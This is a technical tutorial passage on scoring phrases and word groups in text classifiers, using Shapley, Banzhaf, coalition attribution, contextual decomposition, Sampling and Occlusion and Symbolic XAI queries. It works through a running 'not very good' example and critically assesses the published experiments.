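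A score close to zero can be the average of two strong, opposite effects. "Thumbs up" has an isolation score of +3.5 and a removal score of −2.5, which average to its one-player score of +0.5. The phrase moves the classifier strongly towards "positive" when "no" is absent and strongly away from it when "no" is present, so neither of the two Shapley scores describes its effect well.

Agreement between the summed and merged scores can also be misleading, because it is not evidence that a group acts as a unit. Kępczyński and Skibski describe a game in which players A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. No interaction includes more than two players, so the summed and merged scores always agree. A and B score 1 as a pair, but so do A and C, who never work together.

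Kępczyński and Skibski propose the Union Shapley value to distinguish these pairs. It gives a group a 1/|T| share of every interaction T that includes any of its members, regardless of how many. A and C score 1 because removing them would prevent both units from being made, while A and B score 1/2. For "very good", the Union Shapley value is 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.3 = +0.7, lower than both the summed and the merged score. The support for the measure is theoretical so far, and Kępczyński and Skibski call for tests on practical problems.

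### The coalition attribution

In symbols, a partition P creates an attribution conflict, as Zheng and colleagues define it, if any of its groups S satisfies

$$\phi_P(S)\neq\sum_{i\in S}\phi(i)$$

If the score on the left is the Shapley value of S as a single player, the formula in the previous section gives the cause of the conflict. However, Zheng and colleagues define a group's score in another way, which they call the attribution of a coalition:

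$$\varphi(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

Here I(T) is the sum of the AND and OR interactions for T. In the "raining cats and dogs" example, the group formed by "rain" and "-ing" receives two fifths of the interaction among all five tokens. The score excludes any interaction that does not contain the whole group.

For "very good", it includes the pair's own interaction and two thirds of the three-word interaction, which gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Zheng and colleagues then prove that the summed score always has two parts:

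$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi(i)=\varphi(S)+\sum_{\substack{T\cap S\neq\emptyset\\ S\not\subseteq T}}\frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

They call φ(S), written with the curved φ, the shared part of the summed score, and call the rest the conflicting part. For "very good", the conflicting part comes from "good" alone and from "not" with "good", and equals 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The two parts add up to the summed score of 0.9.

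From this, Zheng and colleagues conclude that conflicts come from interactions that include some but not all of a group's words. Without such interactions, the group's score equals the sum of its members' scores, and each member has an equal share. They also recalculated the Shapley values of trained networks from this decomposition, with average errors below one millionth for groups of up to five variables. Because the decomposition is an algebraic identity, these small errors show that the software computed it correctly, but they can't show that the coalition attribution is the right score for a group.

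### Why the two explanations differ

The coalition attribution of "very good" is 0.4, while its one-player score is 1.05. Zheng and colleagues don't compare the two, but the difference follows from the formulas. The coalition attribution leaves out every interaction that includes only part of the phrase, including the effects of single words. The one-player score keeps the full +2 for "good", because the merged phrase always includes that word.

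For a two-word phrase, the two explanations attribute conflict to entirely different interactions:

| Words in T | Zheng and colleagues' classification | Effect on the one-player score minus the summed score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good | conflicting | 0 |
| not, good | conflicting | 0 |
| very, good | shared | 0 |
| not, very, good | shared | +0.15 |

Their claim about the cause of conflict is therefore true of the coalition attribution but not of the Shapley value of a merged phrase. For longer phrases, the two explanations partly overlap. For example, an interaction that includes two words of a three-word phrase and one word outside it counts as conflicting under both.

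Suppose a model has no interactions between words, and two words add 2 and 3 to its output. Their summed score and their one-player score are both 5, so merging them changes nothing. But their coalition attribution is 0, and the entire 5 is classified as conflict.

In the opposite case, "no thumbs up", no interaction includes only one of the words "thumbs" and "up". This meets the condition that, according to Zheng and colleagues, should guarantee agreement. The coalition attribution does equal the summed score of −0.5, but the merged phrase's Shapley value is positive, at +0.5.

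Kępczyński and Skibski analyse the same formula, restricted to AND interactions, and classify it as a measure of a group's synergy rather than its value. They distinguish the two by what happens when a word that acts independently joins a group. The group's value should increase by that word's own effect, but its synergy should fall to zero because the words in the enlarged group don't all work together.

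The coalition attribution behaves like a measure of synergy, or whether words work together. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, a group scores zero if it contains even one word that never affects the output. If the text were "not a very good" and "a" had no effect, "very good" would still score 0.4 but "a very good" would score 0. The complete text "not very good" scores −0.9 in AND terms, although the output is −1.4. These scores make sense for synergy, but they would be misleading in a display meant to show how far each phrase moved the output.

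The coalition attribution also depends on how the analyst divides the output into AND and OR interactions. The group "boring" and "disappointing" scores +2 if we use only AND interactions and −2 if we use only OR interactions, while the two words' Shapley values sum to −2 either way. Zheng and colleagues minimise the total interaction size, which selects the OR description here and gives the sensible −2. In longer texts, they have to fit one parameter for every masked version. Two analysts with identical masked outputs could therefore report different coalition attributions if they fitted these parameters differently. The one-player score avoids this problem because it depends only on the outputs.

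### Measuring whether a phrase acts as a unit

A measure of synergy is well suited to testing whether a model treats a phrase as a unit. Zheng and colleagues propose three metrics for this, each ranging from 0 to 1. The first, R(i), divides the Shapley value of a word i in S into the part from interactions that include the whole phrase and the part from all other interactions:

$$R(i)=\frac{|U_{\text{whole}}|}{|U_{\text{whole}}|+|U_{\text{part}}|},\qquad U_{\text{whole}}=\frac{\varphi(S)}{|S|},\qquad U_{\text{part}}=\phi(i)-U_{\text{whole}}$$

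Interactions with opposite signs can cancel within either part. R′(i) avoids this by adding up the sizes of the interactions, and Q(S) does the same for the whole phrase:

$$R'(i)=\frac{\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{1}{|T|}\,|I(T)|}{\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{1}{|T|}\,|I(T)|},\qquad Q(S)=\frac{\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,|I(T)|}{\sum_{T\cap S\neq\emptyset}\frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}\,|I(T)|}$$

In these two formulas, |I(T)| is the size of the AND interaction plus the size of the OR interaction.

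With only AND interactions, "very good" has a Q of 1.6/5.1 = 0.31. For "very", R and R′ are both 1, because the word has an effect only in combination with "good". For "good", R is 0.29 and R′ is 0.19, because much of its influence comes from its own effect and its interaction with "not". Even a natural phrase like "very good" can have a low Q when one of its words matters by itself, so a low Q doesn't necessarily mean that the grouping is wrong.

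Zheng and colleagues first tested the metrics on networks trained to reproduce 20 artificial functions. Each function was a weighted sum of products of inputs, so its true interactions were known in advance. They compared groups that true interactions always included as a whole, groups that some interactions included as a whole and others only in part, and groups that were only ever included in part. The averages were:

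| Type of group | R | R′ | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always included as a whole | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Mixed | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Only included in part | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

By definition, all three metrics would be exactly 1 for the top row and 0 for the bottom row if a network had learned its function perfectly and the fitting had recovered the true interactions. The results are close to these values, so the experiment shows that the metrics can recover known interactions from a trained network with little error. It doesn't test whether groups with high scores correspond to meaningful phrases.

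Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and LLaMA on SST-2 and compared natural phrases with randomly selected groups of words. An example of a natural phrase is "mesmerizing performances", from a sentence praising a film's leads. An example of a random group is "rivaling blair", from a sentence that describes a film as "easily rivaling blair witch", so the group includes only half of the title. The values of R and R′ are listed in word order.

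| Model | Group | Q | R | R′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | mesmerizing performances | 0.743 | 0.690, 0.677 | 0.682, 0.685 |
| LLaMA | mesmerizing performances | 0.746 | 0.611, 0.726 | 0.652, 0.739 |
| BERT-large | rivaling blair | 0.425 | 0.145, 0.250 | 0.391, 0.466 |

The difference is in the expected direction, and the two models give very similar scores for "mesmerizing performances", but two phrases from different sentences are weak evidence of a general pattern. "Rivaling blair" scores 0.425, which is far above the 0.013 of the artificial groups that were only partly included, and also above the 0.31 for "very good" in the invented example. We can't tell whether 0.425 is low without the distribution of Q for ordinary pairs of words. A stronger test would compare "blair witch" with "rivaling blair" in the same sentence, and repeat this kind of comparison for many sentences.

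Another limitation is that Zheng and colleagues analyzed only ten hand-selected words from each of the two sentences, which have 15 and 20 words. This keeps the number of masked texts to 1,024 per sentence, but an interaction between two selected words may depend on the words left out, and a different selection could change Q. The experiment shows that the metrics can be applied to real classifiers, but it is too small to establish that BERT-large or LLaMA generally groups words as readers do.

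They also analysed KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people, and found that some of the groups of stones it treated as units did not match expert players' intuition. They suggest that these groups may reflect long-term patterns that human players miss. If the phrases a text classifier treats as units don't match readers' intuition, the classifier may likewise have learned a real pattern or a spurious one, or the metric may be wrong. Q alone can't distinguish these cases.

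### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, avoids conflicts when exactly two words are merged. It averages a word's effect over all sets of other words and gives every set the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every order the same weight. Zheng and colleagues prove that this also amounts to dividing up interactions:

$$B(i)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{2^{\,|T|-1}}$$

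Each other word is present in half of the sets. In an interaction among three words, the other two are both present in a quarter of the sets, so each word receives a quarter of the interaction.

| | not | very | good | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate words | −2.225 | +0.275 | +0.775 | −1.175 |
| "Very good" merged | −2.45 | +1.05 (both words) | | −1.4 |

The Banzhaf values of "very" and "good" add up to 1.05, the score of the merged phrase. This property is called 2-efficiency. It holds because two separate words that interact with m outside words each receive 1/2^(m+1) of the interaction's value, and the merged pair receives 1/2^m, which is the same total.

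However, the three separate values don't satisfy completeness. They sum to −1.175 instead of −1.4, because the three words together receive only three quarters of the −0.9. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices for explaining models, attributes this to the fixed weights, which don't generally make the scores add up to the full output.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 2-efficiency roughly as credit being "immune to the merging of players". This is true only of the two merged players. Merging "very good" changes the Banzhaf value of "not" from −2.225 to −2.45, a change of 0.225, compared with 0.15 for its Shapley value. The Banzhaf value therefore achieves additive agreement for pairs but not partition agreement.

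The change in the value of "not" also explains why the words' values can fail to sum to the phrase's value when three words are merged. Merging "not" with the already merged "very good" preserves the total, since −2.45 + 1.05 = −1.4. But the original three values sum to −1.175, because "not" had a different value before the first merge. In general, if an interaction involves k words of a phrase, those words together receive k/2^(k−1) times what the merged phrase receives from it. This ratio is 1 for one or two words, 3/4 for three and 1/2 for four. Unlike with Shapley values, an interaction that lies entirely inside the phrase can therefore make the sum differ from the phrase's value.

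Probabilistic values score a word by averaging its effect over sets of other words, using some choice of weights. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the Shapley value is the only probabilistic value that satisfies completeness, meaning that all the scores sum to the output. The Banzhaf value is the only one that satisfies 2-efficiency, meaning that merging two words preserves their combined score. No choice of weights can therefore guarantee both. According to the paper, 2-efficiency is more appropriate when much of the output comes from interactions that can't be attributed to individuals. For a sentence with negation, this would favour the Banzhaf value for comparing word pairs with their members, and the Shapley value if the scores have to account for the whole output.

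## Phrase scores averaged over contexts

In "not very good", the phrase "very good" has an isolation score of +3 and a removal score of −0.9. The isolation score leaves out the surrounding words, but it comes from running the classifier on a fragment. The removal score uses the real sentence, so it includes the effect of "not". To measure the phrase's own effect within complete sentences, some researchers separate its influence from that of the other words inside the network, while others place the phrase in many different sentences and average its effect.

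### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which separates these influences inside an LSTM. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the hidden state after the last word determines the label. For a chosen phrase, contextual decomposition splits every hidden state h into two parts:

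$$h=\beta+\gamma$$

β is the part due to the phrase alone. γ is everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. The method carries both parts through each operation in the network.

Linear layers are the easiest case. They multiply the hidden state by a matrix W and add a constant bias. Since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ, the split stays exact. The method keeps the bias as a separate part, ζ, for now.

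Products are harder. An LSTM has gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other values to control how much of them passes through. If the gate is βₐ + γₐ + ζₐ and the value is β_b + γ_b + ζ_b, the phrase keeps only the terms that contain β and no γ:

$$\beta=\beta_a\beta_b+\beta_a\zeta_b+\zeta_a\beta_b$$

Suppose a gate of 0.6 (0.4 from the phrase, −0.3 from the other words and 0.5 from the bias) multiplies a value of −0.4 (0.5 from the phrase and −0.9 from the other words). The product is −0.24. The phrase's part is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the remaining −0.69 is assigned to γ. If an LSTM negates "very good" through products like this one, the negation is assigned to γ and the phrase can keep a positive score.

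The third operation is the activation, a curved function such as tanh. Its output can't be split exactly, because the effect of β depends on where γ has already moved the input. Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the parts could enter, with the bias first:

$$\beta'=\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+\zeta)-\sigma(\gamma+\zeta)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\zeta)-\sigma(\zeta)\bigr]$$

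Here σ is the activation. The first bracket is the effect of the phrase's part when the other words' part is present, and the second is the effect when the other words' part is absent. This is a Shapley value with two players. After the last word, a final linear layer turns β into the phrase's score for each label.

### How the surrounding words affect the score

The activation formula contains γ, so the phrase's part depends on the rest of the sentence. Suppose σ is tanh, β is 1 and the bias is 0. The phrase's part is then tanh(1) = 0.76 if the other words contribute nothing, 0.48 if they contribute −2, and 0.40 if they contribute +2.

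If we treated the entire classifier as one activation, the formula would average the phrase's isolation and removal scores. "Very good" would get (3 − 0.9)/2 = +1.05, which is its one-player score. But contextual decomposition applies the formula at every step and discards some interactions at the products, so how much the surrounding words affect the phrase's score depends on the network.

They also enter through the output gate, which multiplies the phrase's part by a number that depends on every word read so far. Murdoch and colleagues left this gate undivided because dividing it did not improve their results.

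Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to other types of network and added a procedure that clusters words into phrases. They called the result agglomerative contextual decomposition, or ACD. For the common ReLU activation, ACD uses β′ = ReLU(β), which doesn't involve γ at all. But it divides the bias b of a linear layer in proportion to the sizes of the two parts:

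$$\beta'=W\beta+\frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\,b$$

The other words still change the phrase's score. If the phrase contributes 2 and the bias is 1, the phrase's part is 2.5 when the other words contribute 2, but 2.25 when they contribute 6.

### Tests on LSTMs

Murdoch and colleagues first compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for three other methods. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and 0.56 for an earlier method for LSTMs.

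The methods differed more on phrases whose sentiment is the opposite of the surrounding text. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition was the only one of the five methods to score "favorite" as positive. Murdoch and colleagues also searched the treebank for reviews containing a long phrase with the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well scores separate positive from negative phrases, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the plain gradient 0.61, single-word removal 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33.

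Murdoch and colleagues treat these results as failures of the older methods, but they are failures only if a phrase's score should match its sentiment when read alone. If the score instead measures a word's effect on the classifier's prediction for a particular text, a negative score for a positive word can be correct.

They also measured negation by subtracting the scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the two together. These values clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting". With single-word removal, the same calculation produced values near zero that overlapped between the two kinds of phrase.

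### The argument for context independence

Subtracting the scores of two parts from the score of the whole shows what combining them adds, but only if the parts' scores don't already include their interaction. Jin and colleagues base their argument for context independence on this point. The running example shows how much the choice of score matters:

| Score used | not | very good | not very good | Added by combining them |
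| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | −0.5 | +3 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| One-player | −2.45 | +1.05 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Removal | −4.4 | −0.9 | −1.4 | +3.9 |

The subtraction recovers the −3.9 of interactions between "not" and "very good" only with isolation scores, because only they leave it out of both parts. Removal scores include it in both parts, so the subtraction removes it twice and the result has the wrong sign. A display built from removal scores would suggest that combining "not" with "very good" made the text more positive.

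Jin and colleagues therefore require a phrase p to have the same score in any two texts x and x̃ that contain it:

$$A(p,x)=A(p,\tilde x)$$

Contextual decomposition and ACD don't meet this condition, because γ affects the activation formula in contextual decomposition and how the bias is divided in ACD.

Their other requirement, non-additivity, is that a phrase's score should not equal the sum of its words' scores. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the two should be equal when a model has no interactions. It is reasonable if it means that the method must allow them to differ.

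### Sampling and Occlusion

Full context independence would require averaging over every sentence that could contain the phrase. Jin and colleagues relax this to N-context independence, which replaces only the N words nearest to the phrase. The score is

$$A_N(p)=\mathbb E_{\hat x_\delta}\bigl[s(x_{-\delta};\hat x_\delta)-s(x_{-\delta}\setminus p;\hat x_\delta)\bigr]$$

where s is the classifier's output, x₋δ is the text without the N neighbouring words, and x̂δ is a sample of words to put in their place. The second term is the output on the same text with the phrase masked. The expression in brackets is therefore a removal score, and the formula averages it over different neighbours. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with one neighbour on each side, we would replace "is" and "interesting" with other plausible words and measure the effect of masking "very" each time.

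For "very good" in the running example, suppose that the sampled word before the phrase is "not" 10% of the time and a neutral word, which we can treat as absent, 90% of the time. The phrase has a removal score of −0.9 after "not" and +3 after a neutral word, so the average is

$$0.1\times(-0.9)+0.9\times3=+2.61$$

although its removal score in the actual sentence is −0.9. If "not" appears in a fraction q of the samples, the average is 3 − 3.9q. Isolation corresponds to q = 0, removal to q = 1 and the one-player score to q = ½. The four scores use the same two outputs of the phrase and differ only in how much weight they give to each context. The Shapley value derives its weights from orders of entry, while Jin and colleagues derive theirs from how often each context occurs in language.

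The simplest way to estimate the average is to find real texts that contain the phrase. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (2020) takes this approach with phrases that begin with a negation. But most long phrases occur only once in a dataset, so there is nothing to average. Jin and colleagues instead train a small language model on the classifier's training data and use it to generate neighbouring words that fit the phrase and the rest of the sentence.

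The Sampling and Occlusion method (SOC) generates 20 sets of neighbours for a phrase, usually covering ten words around it. It runs the classifier twice on each set, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place, and averages the 20 differences in output. This takes 40 runs per phrase and needs no access to the classifier's internals.

### Sampling and Contextual Decomposition

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, or SCD, applies the same average inside the network. It runs the classifier on the sampled texts and records the input h to every activation. It then defines the phrase's part after the activation as

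$$\beta'=\mathbb E_h\bigl[\sigma(h)-\sigma(h-\beta)\bigr]$$

This is the average change in the activation's output when the phrase's part is removed from its input. The γ of the actual sentence now enters only through the distant words that the sampling keeps.

In the tanh example, suppose the other words contribute 0 in 90% of the samples and −2 in 10%. The phrase's part has an effect of 0.76 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so its SCD score is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.71, regardless of what the original neighbours contributed.

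SCD also differs from contextual decomposition in keeping the product terms that combine the phrase with other words. It averages these terms over the samples instead of assigning them to γ. For transformers such as BERT, Jin and colleagues did not decompose the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, and for short phrases they ignored the phrase's effect on the scaling factor in normalisation layers.

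### Comparison with human phrase ratings

This table gives the correlations Jin and colleagues found between phrase scores and the human ratings in SST-2. The "corpus average" uses sentences from the training data in place of generated neighbours.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| Isolation ("direct feed") | 0.489 | 0.559 |
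| Corpus average | 0.474 | 0.496 |
| Removal (occlusion) | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.307 | 0.473 |

SOC clearly outperforms the other methods on BERT. On the LSTM, the top four methods are within 0.03 of one another, and isolation, which needs a single run per phrase, does almost as well as SOC. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues designed for LSTMs, is much less accurate on BERT.

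The results are stronger evidence for averaging over contexts than for non-additivity. GradSHAP is additive, yet it comes within 0.003 of SCD on BERT. When Jin and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole test set, GradSHAP reached 0.608, SCD 0.607 and SOC 0.671.

The treebank ratings favour context-free scores, because raters saw each phrase alone and the treebank has only one rating for each distinct phrase. A method that gives "very good" a score of −0.9 after "not" and +3 elsewhere can't match the phrase's single rating in both places, even if it measures the phrase's effect perfectly.

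This advantage doesn't explain everything, because isolation is the most context-free method in the table and still does much worse than SOC on BERT. A likely reason is that BERT behaves unpredictably on fragments. Jin and colleagues showed how such behaviour can distort isolation scores by training an LSTM on ordinary sentences plus single words with reversed labels. It classified sentences as accurately as before, but the correlation between isolation scores and human phrase ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.09. The correlation stayed above 0.55 for SOC and SCD, which keep the phrase in a sentence and so were little affected by the classifier's behaviour on single words.

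On BERT, the correlation for both methods improved as they replaced more neighbouring words, then levelled off. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that words rarely interact with distant ones. The levelling off may also reflect the length of the reviews, since replacing ten words already changes much of a short sentence. Replacing neighbours with sampled words gave much better results than replacing the same number with padding, and drawing more samples helped too.

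In a separate study, people ranked displays of the scores by how much they would trust the model. For BERT on SST-2, they ranked SOC significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, they ranked SCD above contextual decomposition and isolation. These rankings are weak evidence about the accuracy of the scores, because people may trust a display that matches their own interpretation even if the classifier works differently.

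### General habits and single sentences

A score of +2.61 for "very good" describes how the classifier usually responds to the phrase, but we can't infer from it what the phrase did in "not very good". A user who wants to know why a review containing "not very good" received a negative label could reasonably object that the score doesn't explain that label.

Jin and colleagues accept that their method gives global explanations, which describe a model's average behaviour, but argue that global scores can still explain a single prediction when they are displayed in a hierarchy. A reader who sees +2.61 for "very good" and −1.4 for the complete text could infer that "not" reversed the phrase. Jin and colleagues also suggest using global and local explanations together.

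The reply is convincing for a reader who wants to see where the sentiment changes. The complete text has no neighbours to replace, so its score is specific to this text, and the change from +2.61 to −1.4 is easy to see. The size of the change is harder to interpret because it depends partly on other sentences. Suppose the words sampled after "not" are "very good" half the time and "bad" the other half. "Not" changes the output by −4.4 before "very good" and by +2.5 before "bad", so its average score is −0.95. Combining "not" with "very good" would then appear to add −1.4 − 2.61 + 0.95 = −3.06, although the interactions in this text total −3.9. A language model trained on different reviews would give a different figure for the same classifier and text.

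Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Extend and Explain*, raise the opposite concern, that SOC may not remove enough of the context. A good language model will generate neighbouring words that resemble the original ones. In a scathing review, for example, it might put "not" before "very good" 60% of the time, and the score would fall from +2.61 to 3 − 3.9 × 0.6 = +0.66. SOC scores therefore still depend partly on the sentence, and the quality of the language model affects how much.

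### Deletion tests and medical notes

In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) tested these methods' word scores for LSTMs by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The average fall on SST was 0.384 for contextual decomposition and 0.441 for single-word removal. On longer IMDB film reviews, it was 0.495 and 0.630.

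Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, found a similar gap for ACD on BERT. Averaged over two datasets and two ways of hiding words, the probability fell by 47.9 points with ACD and 52.5 with single-word removal.

Deletion tests have the opposite bias to the treebank ratings. They favour methods that find the words that matter in a particular text. A removal score measures this context-specific effect, which a context-independent score is meant to average out. A low score on these tests is therefore not decisive evidence against contextual decomposition. On BERT, however, contextual decomposition and ACD also did worst against the phrase ratings, which should have favoured them.

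Stremmel and colleagues compared SOC with their own Masked Sampling Procedure on a transformer that assigns diagnoses to hospital discharge summaries. Their procedure masks random blocks of ten tokens throughout the document and compares the predictions with and without each block. Two clinicians judged 400 blocks from each method without knowing which method had chosen them. They found 72 and 75 of the procedure's blocks informative for the diagnosis, compared with 41 and 45 for SOC and 7 and 10 for random selection.

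Repetition may explain part of the gap. SOC replaces only the words near a block, so if a summary mentions a disease in several places, masking one mention leaves the others in place and has little effect. Jin and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested using Shapley values instead of simple removal for long texts. However, the clinicians judged medical relevance rather than influence on the model.

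SOC was also slow, averaging 17.8 hours per summary, compared with 0.9 hours for the procedure at the setting the clinicians evaluated. Stremmel and colleagues describe the procedure as up to 100 times faster, but that figure is for a setting that masks half of the blocks at once.

### Correcting a hate-speech classifier

Context-averaged scores are most useful for studying a model's general behaviour. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used SOC to examine BERT classifiers that often labelled harmless sentences as hate speech because the sentences named a group. Averaged over a test set, the scores of words such as "muslim" and "jews" were among the 20 highest for the label "hate".

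They then retrained the classifier with a penalty equal to the squared SOC scores of 25 group names, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. They compared this with deleting the names from the data and with penalizing ordinary removal scores. The table shows results for classifiers trained on posts from the social network Gab. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The news articles contain group names but were assumed to contain no hate speech.

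| Classifier | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Removal penalty, strength 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| SOC penalty, strength 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| SOC penalty, strength 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms about as much as the two alternatives did and lowered accuracy less on Gab. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the classifier can still use a group name in combination with other words, because SOC penalizes the name's effect averaged over contexts. The evidence for this accuracy advantage is modest, since F1 varied by one to three points between training runs and the corresponding BERT classifiers all scored between 53.8 and 55.6 on a second dataset, from the forum Stormfront.

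### Later uses of contextual decomposition

Researchers have also used contextual decomposition to study how language models process grammar. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) generalises the method and reports that an LSTM treated singular and masculine as defaults, so information from the words themselves mattered mainly for plural and feminine phrases. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) uses it to measure how strongly two stretches of text depend on each other. Among words the same distance apart in the sentence, the dependence was weaker between those further apart grammatically. Singhvi and colleagues later found a similar pattern in BERT and GPT-2.

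*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added rules for attention, which SCD had only partly decomposed. Attention compares a "query" from one position with a "key" from another to set how much information passes between them. The rules compute the phrase's part from the β parts of the query and key, and assign every combination with other words to γ. They divide biases proportionally between β and γ, as ACD does, so the surrounding words can still influence β.

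Hsu and colleagues used the rules to find which attention components perform a task, and did not score phrases. On three standard tasks, their method scored 97% on average, where 50% is chance, at identifying the components that researchers had found by hand. It took seconds, while an earlier automated method took hours. These results show that the decomposition can trace influence through a transformer, but they don't test whether its phrase scores would match human ratings better than those from the older rules, for which Jin and colleagues measured 0.307 on BERT.

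## Scoring word sets with logical queries

Isolation, removal and context-averaged scores for "very good" differ because each counts a different selection of the interactions between words. In Symbolic XAI, the analyst makes that selection explicit by writing a logical formula, called a query, such as "good AND NOT not", which the method then scores. Schnake and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *Information Fusion* in June 2025. Schnake, Jafari and colleagues (2025) describe it as a bridge between heatmaps, which typically show one level of detail, and rule-based explanations, which are more expressive but often fail to capture what the model does.

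### How a query gets its score

The method first splits the output into one term for every set of words. If the terms come from masking, they are the interactions I(T). A query is then true or false for each set, depending on which words the set contains, and its score is the sum of the terms for which it is true:

$$R(q)=\sum_{T:\;q(T)\text{ is true}} I(T)$$

For "not very good", three queries about "not" and "good" give:

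| Query | Sets for which it is true | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not AND good | "not good", "not very good" | −3 − 0.9 | −3.9 |
| good AND NOT not | "good", "very good" | 2 + 1 | +3 |
| not AND NOT good | "not", "not very" | −0.5 + 0 | −0.5 |

These scores sum to −1.4, the output on the full text. Every set except "very" alone, whose term is 0, satisfies exactly one of the queries.

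In *Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the method's developers work, uses the same phrase to explain the first two queries. Its scores have the opposite signs from those in the table because they are for the label "negative". Only "not AND good" shows whether the model has learned the negation. A classifier that only added −0.5 for "not" and +2 for "good" would still give "good AND NOT not" a positive score, but would give "not AND good" a score of 0.

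We can compute such scores by masking words, without finding every term. The score for "good AND NOT not" is the effect of adding "good" to the text with "not" masked, which is 3 − 0 = 3. Scoring "not AND good" takes four classifier outputs, the same four that Singhvi and colleagues compared for each pair of tokens. A query that requires k words and excludes any number of others takes 2ᵏ outputs, however long the text is.

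### Any of the words or all of them

To score a phrase, the analyst first has to turn it into a logical query. "Very good" could become "very OR good", which counts every term that contains at least one of the words, or "very AND good", which counts only terms that contain both. The analyst also has to decide whether to count terms that include words outside the phrase.

| Reading of "very good" | Outside words allowed | Outside words excluded |
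| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of its words | −0.9 | +3 |
| All of its words | +0.1 | +1 |

The any-word scores are the phrase's removal score (−0.9) and its isolation score (+3).

When outside words are allowed, the sign of the score depends on whether the query uses OR or AND. "Very OR good" includes the −3 interaction between "not" and "good", since "good" alone satisfies the query. "Very AND good" excludes that interaction and the +2 for "good". It includes only the +1 of emphasis and the −0.9 by which "not" cancels most of it, for a score of +0.1. "Very" and "good" therefore still reinforce each other slightly after "not", although the phrase as a whole lowers the output.

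The any-word reading works well for showing how far each phrase moved the decision. The all-words reading is better for testing whether a combination matters, but one irrelevant word in the phrase can reduce its score to zero. Zheng and colleagues' coalition attribution has the same weakness because it selects the same terms, though it gives the phrase only a share of each term that also includes words outside the phrase.

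### Weights that make queries sum to the output

Queries can overlap. "Very OR good" scores −0.9 and "not" scores −4.4, a total of −5.3 for an output of −1.4, because both queries count the −3 and the −0.9. To prevent this double counting, Symbolic XAI can weight the terms. If c(T) is the number of queries on the analyst's list that are true for T, each of them receives an equal share:

$$R(q)=\sum_{T:\;q(T)\text{ is true}}\frac{I(T)}{c(T)}$$

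The scores then sum to the output, provided every non-zero term satisfies at least one query. If each query is a single word, c(T) is the number of words in T and the scores are Shapley values.

With the two queries "very OR good" and "not", the phrase gets its one-player score of +1.05 and "not" gets −2.45. The weights therefore restore completeness, which again makes the scores depend on how the analyst divides the text.

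The dependence is now wider because the list need not be a partition. Suppose a display shows all three words and the phrase "very OR good", and the analyst wants the four scores to sum to the output. Under the weights, "not" scores −1.73, while "very", "good" and the phrase each score +0.11. The phrase has lost nine tenths of its score only because the display also lists its two words, and "good" now looks no more important than "very".

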